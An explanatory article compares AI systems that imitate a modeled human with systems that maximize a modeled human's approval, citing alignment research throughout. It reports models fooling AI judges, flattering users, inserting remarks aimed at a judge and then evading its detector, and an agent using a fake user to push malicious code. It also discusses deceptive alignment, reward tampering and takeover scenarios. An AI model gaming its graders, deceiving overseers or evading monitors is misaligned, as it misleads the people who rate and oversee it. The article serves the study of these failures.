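# Imitating a Modeled Human versus Optimizing for a Modeled Human's Approval

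## Two ways to use a model of a person

In AI safety research, a human model is a learned predictor of what a person would do, or of how a person would rate something. A system with such a model can either do what the model predicts the person would do or search for the action the model predicts the person would rate highest. Even when both methods use data from the same person, and the same data, their results can differ sharply where the model is wrong.

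An imitating system acts by sampling from a prediction of what a person would do. If the model gives a 60% chance that the person would write a certain reply, the system writes that reply 60% of the time. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a "copycat". In his view, its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

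Approval maximization uses an approval model, a human model that predicts the rating a person would give a proposed action. The system takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes agents of this kind, which take the action that a human overseer would rate highest after long thought. The overseer is the person, real or modeled, whose ratings guide the agent.

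Chatbot developers have long used both imitation and optimization for approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a setup in which a language model first learns to imitate replies that people wrote. Training or selection then favors replies that score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a person will prefer.

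### Why replace a live judge with a model

One reason is that human ratings are expensive, while a trained predictor can score millions of actions. The other is safety, because an agent rewarded by a live person can earn more by manipulating that person as well as by doing the task better.

Flattery is a mild form of this, and it is already common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Participants who discussed a real past conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering models more, so developers who optimize for user satisfaction risk making models more flattering.

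*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the stronger form, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Its running example is a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and visiting the user would correct it. Two switches on the grid also set the rewards directly. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learning agent is to flip the switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, and then collect everything.

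One remedy in their analysis has the agent score each simulated future with its current reward function. If the agent also plans as if later changes to that function would not affect its own behavior, it gains nothing by interfering with the function, provided that the function scores only states of the world and has no direct effect on the world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and Krakovna, 2020) seeks similar protection when the agent can influence every source of feedback. Its method aims to keep each action being optimized independent of any corruption in the feedback on that action.

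A fixed human model offers a simple form of protection against manipulation. The agent submits a proposed action to a stored predictor and receives a score, and it cannot change the predictor by charming or pressuring the person. But the model has to predict how the person would rate the action before the agent carries it out. If it predicted how the person would feel afterwards, it would give high scores to successful flattery, and the agent would again have an incentive to manipulate the person.

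Even a well-posed fixed model can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward process from gaming it, where the agent leaves the process alone but collects reward that the designer never meant to give. Holding the model fixed addresses only tampering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the remaining gap as an ongoing problem for the field, since even a reward model with nearly perfect training is at best correlated with how well a system performs in use.

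A model's score can mislead because the model mispredicts the person, or because it correctly predicts a person who is mistaken or who wants something other than a good answer. Recent experiments approximate each of these cases.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them whenever a frozen AI judge, without access to the correct answers, accepted a solution as correct. Under one judge, the acceptance rate for the smallest model's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. The incorrect solutions that judges accepted read well. For example, one accepted by a stronger judge correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

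In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot using the emotional reactions of simulated users, played by another language model, as the reward. They gave some of these users a private wish to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community votes. For every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the simulated users, the chatbot cleared at-fault posters three to four percentage points more often. It treated posters almost the same way when they had asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong. The simulator worked as intended, rewarding validation on behalf of characters who wanted it, so replacing live users with simulated ones preserved the incentive to flatter.

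### A running example

A small example shows exactly how the two procedures differ. Someone asks a person for a written reply, and the person's replies fall into four kinds.

| Reply | How often the person gives it | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Deceptive | 0.1% | 10 | −100 |

Modeled approval is the approval model's score for a reply, and true value is how good the reply actually is. The second column is the base distribution, the probabilities of actions before any optimization, which here come directly from human behavior. The deceptive reply is an exploit, meaning a bad action that the approval model rates highly. It looks better than any honest reply could, and it does great harm.

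A perfect imitator draws from the second column. Its average true value is

0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.099 × 8 + 0.001 × (−100) = 4.292,

or about 4.3. It gives the deceptive reply once in a thousand times, as the person does, and this lowers the average by 0.1. Approval maximization ignores the second column and takes the reply with the top score. That is the deceptive one, every time, for a modeled approval of 10 and a true value of −100.

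If the deceptive reply were not on the list, maximization would give the excellent reply every time and score 8. Imitation scores only a little over half that because it reproduces the person's careless replies along with the good ones. This difference is why designers want to optimize.

The approval model in the example is also very accurate by the usual test, since it is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 replies the person would write. A designer who checked it on 100 such replies would have a 90% chance of finding no mistake. But the maximizer doesn't sample its replies from the base distribution, as this test does.

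The numbers are assumed, and the result of the comparison depends on the −100. If the top-scoring reply were only mediocre, with any true value above about 4.4, maximization would do better than imitation. Maximization is dangerous only when the model overrates an action that is also much worse than ordinary behavior.

The same thing can happen in a less lopsided example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives one with three outputs, whose chances of being acceptable are 90%, 60% and 40%. In the base distribution, the worst output appears 2% of the time and the other two appear 49% of the time each. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and the worst output has so much of that feature that its reward is 0.64, slightly above the best output's 0.62. Reward and acceptability are still positively correlated across the base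 distribution, so the reward looks informative. Average acceptability starts at 74.3% and falls to 40% as optimization becomes extreme.

### Why maximization picks out a judge's errors

A maximizer selects the action with the highest score, which is the sum of the action's true value and the judge's error about it. An action can therefore score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The highest scores are often partly due to overrating, even though the maximizer doesn't search for the judge's mistakes.

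Smith and Winkler (2006) proved a version of this for ordinary business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the size of the effect with options that are all worth zero and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by about 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are thirty, because a larger set is more likely to contain a large overestimate.

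The effect is worse when the judge is less reliable about some actions than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, which the agent estimates with a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. Although the estimates are unbiased in both groups, a losing action gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten, because only the losing actions' estimates vary enough to reach high values. Something similar can happen with a human judge. Christiano notes in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* that an overseer may fail to understand some actions and so overrate them, and that a maximizer might find and take those actions.

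Random error alone, however, often leads to disappointment rather than disaster. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where true value and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score then adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true value, equal to the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If error accounts for half the variance in scores, that fraction is one half. The top-scoring action is less good than it looks but is still the best choice available. In their experiments, though, true reward rose with optimization and later fell. They conclude that errors that don't fit these assumptions, or some other mechanism, must have caused the fall.

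The running example has the less well-behaved kind of error. The approval model scores honest replies correctly but is off by 110 points on the deceptive one. That reply's deceptiveness causes both its high score and its harm. Averaging over more honest replies would not reveal the error.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which lowers the very high estimates. In the example, this would work if the designer already believed that a score of 10 more often means deception than brilliance. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that the prior and the estimates of reliability can also contain mistakes, which a wide enough search will find.

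### Between the two extremes

Most practical designs combine imitation and optimization. They use the approval model to improve on ordinary human behavior and the base distribution to keep actions from straying too far from it. A system might sample several replies and keep the one with the highest score, or training might penalize it for departing from the base distribution. A quantilizer samples at random from the better-scoring part of human behavior.

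In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano favors such mixtures because the two methods suit different levels of ability. Maximizing approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits reasoners powerful enough to reproduce what a person does. Real systems are strong in some respects and weak in others, so a system may be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

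These designs differ in optimization strength, which is how far selection by score moves the choice of action from the base distribution. A common measure is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. In the running example, imitation has a KL divergence of zero. Maximization puts all its probability on a reply that had a probability of 0.001 in the base distribution, so its KL divergence is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples to produce both the gains and the damage, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

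Low optimization strength may help make the intermediate designs safe, because a weak search rarely reaches the exploit, but the judge's accuracy and the wishes built into it evidently matter too. When Wang trained the same small model by the same procedure against two judges from one family, the weaker judge ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers and the stronger one 47%. Zhang and colleagues compared chatbots that had moved equally far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, and found that the excess endorsement depended on how many of the simulated users wanted validation. Without such users, their main model stayed within three percentage points of its original rate however far training had moved it. These results leave open how much of a modeled judge's protection comes from the weakness of the search and how much from something else.

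## Imitating what the person would do

Imitation learning treats the person and the system as policies, rules that assign a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far. Imitation is exact when the two policies assign the same probabilities in every situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) aim for events to unfold much as they would have if the person had been acting all along. This is hard because one mistake while the system is learning can completely change what happens afterward.

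The simplest way to train an imitator is to record demonstrations of what a person does in many situations, then adjust the model to give those actions higher probability. The usual penalty for each recorded action is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the person took each action in each situation. The penalty does not depend on whether an action turned out well.

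In the running example, a perfect copy of the person's habits has an average penalty of 0.90 nats per reply. Suppose another model swaps two of the frequencies, giving careless replies 9.9% of the time and excellent ones 30%. Its replies have a higher average true value, 5.5 instead of 4.3. But its penalty is also higher, at 1.13 nats, so further training would make it more careless.

### Training an imitator to fool a classifier

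Another way to train an imitator does involve a search. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train two networks against each other. A classifier estimates the probability D that a given pair of situation and action came from the imitator rather than the person. Reinforcement learning trains the imitator to lower log D, which rewards behavior that the classifier rates as likely human. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the imitator as "fooling" the classifier by performing optimally under a reward function that the classifier defines.

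The method matches how often each pair of situation and action comes up while the policy runs, with later steps counting for less. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as minimizing

D_JS(ρ_imitator, ρ_person) − λH.

Here each ρ is one of those frequency distributions, and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical. H measures how random the imitator's choices are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. The goal is still to match the person, but the method does so by optimizing against a learned model. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that the link to Jensen-Shannon divergence holds for a classifier of infinite capacity. A real classifier can miss some differences, and training then gives the imitator no reason to correct them.

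The classifier also has to keep learning. Suppose the imitator in the running example gives excellent replies only 3% of the time, while the person gives them 9.9% of the time. An ideal classifier shown equal numbers of replies from each would judge an excellent reply 77% likely to be human, because 0.099/(0.099 + 0.03) is about 0.77. Suppose also that the imitator gives every other kind of reply about as often as the person does, or more often. If the classifier stops learning at this point, the imitator scores highest by writing excellent replies every time. A retrained classifier would then rate an excellent reply only 9% likely to be human, because the imitator would be giving them far more often than the person does. Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that if the classifier is trained only on the imitator's latest strategy, the two can keep cycling indefinitely.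 One remedy is to train the classifier on every strategy the imitator has used so far.

*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of human behavior, built for uses such as playing the customer when developers test a service chatbot. The team first trained a language model to imitate people by predicting text from 21.4 million interactions in 62 public datasets. Their 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out human turns fell from 12.5 to 5.0, and its replies came to match people's in length.

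They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of 23 benchmark tasks, with no KL penalty to keep the experts near their starting point. Where a task had no checkable answer, another language model judged the results. In Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations, the expert began inserting remarks aimed at the judge, such as a statement that the relationship score should be perfect. A detector found this behavior in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. When the researchers penalized it during training, the detected rate fell to nearly zero. But this also trained the model to avoid detection, so some manipulation may have gone unnoticed.

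On two other benchmarks, Humanual and Coser, the judge subtracted points for each mistake it found. A short, vague reply gives a judge little to fault, and in Humanual the expert's answers collapsed into phrases like "I'm fine". People do say that, so a judge who sees one reply at a time may have no reason to object. But the model failed as an imitation because it used such phrases far more often than people do. The researchers replaced the error count with a scoring rubric, and in Humanual they also rewarded replies for matching the length and wording of what real people had written. This stopped the collapse, partly because replies were again compared directly with human behavior.

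The second stage did improve the simulator overall. Its average benchmark score rose from 26.9 before this training to 41.1 after imitation, and to 64.6 after the researchers distilled the experts' best outputs into it. On the judged tasks, however, the same judge supplied both the training reward and the final score. Better evidence comes from a separate test on customer-service conversations, where the final model's reactions to the chatbot scored 93.2 for similarity to human reactions, against 93.5 for real people.

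### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. Their argument, published in *AI Magazine*, has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained such control would accept human extinction.
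3. A system that took total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The conclusion covers only extinction. A faithful imitator would still lie, cheat and make mistakes as often as the people it copies. The first premise is true partly because people have lacked the opportunity, since no person has been able to work as fast as software or run as many copies of themselves. The second premise covers people who get the opportunity, but it rests on a judgment about human nature because nobody has observed such a case.

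Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Cohen and Hutter restate six objections in their own words and answer them. Most of these objections describe how a predictor could fit human data well and still behave dangerously. Some of the people who first raised them hold them only tentatively. Christiano, for instance, considers his own merely possible.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects that imitation may be imperfect. Planning optimally is often a simpler idea than planning as a human would, so a learner biased toward simple explanations might model people working toward a goal as optimal planners, and then plan optimally itself. For many goals, the optimal plan begins with taking control of everything that could interfere.

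Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations but plans optimally in a few is more complicated than one that acts like a human in all of them. No human has ever planned optimally in the sense that includes seizing the world, so the data contain nothing that looks like it. And an advanced learner will probably make any small change to its model that would help it predict people better. This last point is more convincing for a system that has finished learning than for one partway through training, which might have learned to plan before it learned the limits of human planning.

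Other objections concern goals that arise inside the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. A component that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and control over humanity would help it achieve that goal, as it would most others. Cohen and Hutter respond that the component chooses actions based on its beliefs about their consequences. Its past actions have affected only the computation it belongs to, so the simplest belief that fits its experience is that its actions have no effects after the computation ends. The component may know a great deal about the Earth, since it helps to predict people who live there, but it can't tell from this how actions it hasn't tried would change the Earth. Adding beliefs about those effects would make its overall set of beliefs more complicated.

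Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that this ability is dangerous in itself. A planning routine takes a goal, the available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails, no computers appear unless something sends the emails. The simulation uses the plan to predict what a person would do, and in this objection Yudkowsky gives no reason to think that anything would carry it out.

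The most discussed version of the worry is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, a component with its own goal imitates people well during training so that training will leave it unchanged, then pursues its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involved reinforcement learning agents, and that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception could happen. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in an imitator. First, the component would need to believe that it will persist after the next training update and can act on the world later, although nothing in its task requires that belief. Second, the component would add nothing useful. If another part of the network computes what a person would do, the scheming component's only job during training is to approve the result,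 so training would tend to replace it with a simpler component that always approves.

They concede that the second reason is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the network uses the same parameters to imitate people and to decide whether to imitate them, training cannot remove the decision as easily, though they still expect it to do so gradually.

Christiano objects that a predictor might simulate dangerous agents. The predictor considers many explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data on purpose. Those beings could imitate humans faithfully for a long time, then insert well-timed mistakes that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose our world from some range of worlds worth influencing, so a hypothesis in which the data come straight from that range, with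 no beings involved, explains the same observations more simply. Otherwise, people would have equal reason to think that someone had staged their own lives.

The other objection comes from a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an AI starts to treat its recent behavior as the opening of a story about a superintelligent machine, then continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would treat its behavior this way only if someone arranged for it to. Even then, they argue, it would be predicting a human author, who can't write a working plan to take over the world without knowing how to do it. This reply holds only if the imitator is no more capable than the people it imitates. It is weaker for smaller disasters, since human authors do know how to cause those.

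The argument also applies only to imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping a reinforcement learning agent close to a learned imitator is not a reliable safeguard.

### When the system cannot copy the person

The safety advantage that Christiano sees in a copycat depends on how well a real system can imitate people. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he argues that most real systems won't be able to copy people exactly in any complex task.

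His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but by several natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. If the robot always fails, it does the same thing as the person 5% of the time, and its KL divergence from the person's behavior is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, it does something the person never does, and the KL divergence is infinite.

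Imitating a person can also be harder than manipulating one. A system that imitates someone has to match them in everything the task involves, while manipulating them takes only one message that they overrate. Wang's smallest model is a similar case, since it learned to fool a judge while its mathematics got worse. A designer whose system imitates badly might turn to maximizing ratings instead, which Christiano calls a sensible response. But if the system can also fool the person who gives the ratings, neither method is safe to rely on.

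In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person do the task in a way the system can copy. In his three-player game, Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system learning the task, and Eva is another AI system that acts as evaluator. The task, such as writing an explanation of a certain quality, doesn't need a formal test of success, but Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure.

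In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced which attempt. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. Training rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh, not for completing the task. Play continues until Eva can't tell the two apart, Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would at first identify Hugh by his speed, so Hugh would slow down and take 10 seconds. Arthur could then match his successes. Because Hugh always succeeds, Eva could identify Arthur if his blocks ever collapsed. The robot would end up stacking the blocks slowly, as the designer wanted.

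*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar case from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do, so Eva concludes that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy Eva may then waste time chasing stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The solution is for the human to find out what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

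The game can teach Arthur a task if the task is inside what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. A task is outside the intersection if Eva can learn to divide all the ways of completing it into two sets, H and A, such that Hugh cannot learn to succeed by any method in A and Arthur cannot learn to succeed by any method in H. Otherwise, the task is inside it.

Both players can stack blocks slowly. If Eva puts slow stacking in H, Arthur can succeed by a method in H, and if she puts it in A, Hugh can succeed by a method in A. No division separates their methods, so under the definition the intersection can stack blocks. But suppose Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A, so the intersection can't move, although both players can.

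The definition also explains why the game fails when it does. If Arthur isn't completing the task, Eva can distinguish it from Hugh, who always completes it. The way she distinguishes them divides the possible methods into those that look like Hugh's and those that look like Arthur's. Neither player can find a successful method in the other's group, because they would have used it if they could.

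This approach is attractive for safety because neither AI system is optimized for effects in the world. All the optimization toward completing the task happens in Hugh's decisions. Hugh is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognize one, Eva can treat it as a sign of Arthur, which gives Arthur an incentive to avoid such actions. The same game can continue after training with little human work. Arthur usually acts alone, but occasionally the system pauses before carrying out Arthur's action. Hugh produces his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is whose. Arthur gains a point if Eva is wrong and loses one if Eva is right.

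But Arthur is still optimized against a learned judge. If it became much more capable than Eva, it might find harmful actions that Eva mistakes for Hugh's. Christiano acknowledges that experiments with adversarial networks show that the imitator and the judge need to be roughly equal in capability. Hugh also has to understand Eva's model well enough to know what to change, and he may need AI assistants for this.

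### The ceiling on imitation

Imitation limits a system to roughly human performance. According to *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, one weakness of the adversarial method is that flawed demonstrations produce a flawed imitator. Christiano makes the same point about an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which can never outperform its expert and copies every quirk of the expert that a linear measurement can detect. Meeting halfway can lower performance further, because the intersection of two players may be much weaker than either.

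An imitator could do more if it imitated a person who has help. An AI system might handle a robot's basic motions while a person decides how to combine them, and a second system could then learn to imitate the pair. Christiano suspects that this approach could make full use of whatever AI can do, but calls it a big open question. It also makes the safety argument less simple, since the second system is no longer copying a person alone.

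Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that imitation also misses something important about people, their ability to keep improving. In his thought experiment, a deep Q network, a standard reinforcement learning system, learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million iterations. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, watches and learns to predict the Q network's next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the moves it saw, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it watched, as a system that was still learning could.

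The original network improved by changing its weights over millions of steps, each building on the last. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program, but a transformer can consider only those it can compute. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate Joe's learning over the years it would take him to build a new field of knowledge.

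One of the two main objections in readers' comments on the essay was that a language model can write notes to itself, and so carry what it has worked out from one step to the next. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. He predicted that the model could not build on the subject, because it would have to produce each word from the textbook and its own notes without the understanding that only a change of weights can provide. His critics replied that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes said that nobody had done the experiment, so his argument rests on a judgment about what transformers can learn in practice.

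The other objection was that Byrnes had found a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. A network with enough internal memory could in principle store another system's weights in it and update them as that system would. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but did not believe that any practical amount of training would produce such a network. On this view, his title overstates the case, although his conclusion still applies to the imitators that developers build now.

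Byrnes does not claim that language models can't become superintelligent. Today's leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show what imitation alone can do. Other researchers are working on ways to update a model's weights as it learns. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) presents one but still describes the problem as a fundamental challenge. If such a method works, Byrnes would credit the learning to the procedure that updates the weights. Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer be enough, because abilities gained that way need not resemble anything a human has done.

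## Choosing what the person would approve of

An imitator does roughly as well as the person it copies, but an agent that chooses actions by how a person would rate them can do better, because people often recognize good actions they would not have thought of. Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Hugh is again the human overseer, and Arthur is the AI system.

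Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur can use a system that assigns a probability to any sentence in plain language. Arthur uses it to estimate how Hugh would rate each action on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

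Because the ratings are predictions, the real Hugh doesn't have to provide them, and one person can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also take far more care than anyone would take over a real decision, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can judge smaller choices too. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which lines of play to explore instead of the final move.

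Arthur takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hopes to raise this limit in stages, with Arthur helping Hugh to judge or overseeing a more capable successor. Giving the imagined Hugh unlimited time to reflect is riskier, because it might change his priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

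### The case for the design

Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal its designers specified. If that goal is wrong, a capable agent has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Arthur has no fixed goal to protect, so it will shut itself down, change how it reasons or replace its overseer if Hugh would approve of that.

Judging actions is also easier for a person than judging outcomes. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano points out that nobody is wise enough to evaluate a whole future that may last billions of years. To guide an AI's action, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence, but doesn't have to find out where it is.

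Christiano also argues that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and judged proposals superficially, Arthur would do mediocre work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of hiding it. This is plausible for an overseer who is careless about everything, but less reassuring in the running example, where one error in the approval model leads the agent to give the deceptive reply every time. The agent would not conceal the harm unless the model also rated concealment highly, but one harmful action may be enough to cause serious damage.

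### Why ratings must reflect risk

Even an overseer who knows all the facts can give ratings that lead to bad decisions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving has a 99% chance of being the best action, so its expected rating is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for staying put. Arthur drives, because Hugh's ratings give a fatal crossing the same 0 as a needless delay.

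To correct this, Christiano suggests that Hugh judge Arthur by what Arthur knew, and give driving a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Without that knowledge, Arthur's best action is to stay put, even if the bridge would have held.

Hugh can also make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose he gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and staying put 0.995. The expected rating for driving is still 0.99, so Arthur stays put. With a 1% risk of collapse, this works as long as Hugh considers an unnecessary delay less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse.

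Christiano recommends both corrections, which are easier to make if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking. An overseer's hindsight and extra knowledge can make their ratings worse guides to action if they forget what the agent didn't know.

### Approval before and after the action

People often confuse two agents that both seem to maximize Hugh's approval. A later-approval agent predicts how Hugh will feel after it acts, so it can gain by deceiving him or by making him easier to please. A present-approval agent predicts what Hugh, as he is now, would say about the proposed action. Christiano's Arthur is meant to be a present-approval agent. Hugh would object to a plan to deceive him, so it gets a low score even if it would succeed.

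Suppose a task has failed, and the agent can report either failure or success. If Hugh understood the situation, he would rate the honest report 0.6 and the false one 0.1. If he received the false report and believed it, he would rate it 1. The later-approval agent therefore lies to get the rating of 1, while the present-approval agent tells the truth because it goes by the ratings Hugh would give if he understood the situation.

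The difference already matters in practice. In *Sock puppets*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's November 2026 warning that AI systems are learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that used a fake user to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares the present-approval design with observation-utility agents, which judge each possible future with their current utility function, the rule that assigns values to outcomes. Everitt and colleagues later analyzed this use of the current utility function as a remedy for reward tampering.

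Evaluating plans with the agent's current utility function solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which an agent takes over whatever supplies its reward. The hard problem appears when the utility function depends on how much a person likes the result, because the agent can then manipulate the person without changing the function. Approval-direction applies the same remedy by using the person's judgment to evaluate the plan.

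| Agent | How it scores a plan | What it may gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Predicts the reward it will receive | Taking over the source of reward |
| Observation-utility agent whose goal is a satisfied person | Applies its current utility function to the predicted result | Manipulating the person |
| Approval-directed agent | Predicts the person's present rating of the action | Actions that the person overrates |

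Demski notes two new problems with approval-directed agents. Designers need a reason to trust the learned model of human judgment, and the agents have to compete with systems that plan ahead. Christiano handles planning by having Hugh, the overseer, rate an action by the consequences he expects from it, so that the foresight comes from him. MONA, a more recent training method, also relies on the overseer for foresight.

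Present approval is also harder to specify when Arthur has to learn it from examples. In this version of Christiano's design, Hugh can later rate any action from any earlier time, including actions Arthur didn't take. A sufficiently capable Arthur learns that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh will eventually enter. Arthur may have misled Hugh by then, so its prediction of the rating depends partly on what it expects itself to do.

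The example of the failed task shows how this could go wrong. If Hugh believes that the task succeeded, he rates the false report 1 and would rate a report of failure only 0.2, because it would look like an error. Let p be the probability, in Arthur's estimate, that it will have misled Hugh by the time he enters his ratings. The expected ratings are

honest report: 0.6(1 − p) + 0.2p

false report: 0.1(1 − p) + 1p.

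The false report has the higher expected rating when p is above 5/13, or about 38%. Arthur therefore has a reason to do whichever it expects to do, lie or be honest. A later-approval agent lies regardless of what it expects. Christiano thought the version trained on examples might work with appropriate caution, but he would not want to use it where the stakes were high. Specifying that the ratings come from Hugh as he was before the action makes p zero, but Arthur then has to learn a more precise concept than "the number Hugh enters".

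### When the overseer is wrong

Present approval protects Hugh from plans he would recognize as manipulative, but not from plans he misjudges, such as the deceptive reply in the running example. Hugh might uncover the deception after a few hours' thought, and a model that predicted this would lower the rating. But longer thought corrects only the mistakes Hugh would eventually notice, and a search for the top rating can still find plans that exploit the others.

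*Abstract approval-direction* notes that even if people rate actions before an agent carries them out, the agent has an incentive to propose actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as the person sees them. Some AI safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. Replacing the person with an accurate model doesn't necessarily help. If reading a proposal would mislead Hugh into approving it, a model that predicts his response will give the proposal a high score.

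Christiano proposes to address overrated actions by making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would choose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, not because it leads to a highly rated action.

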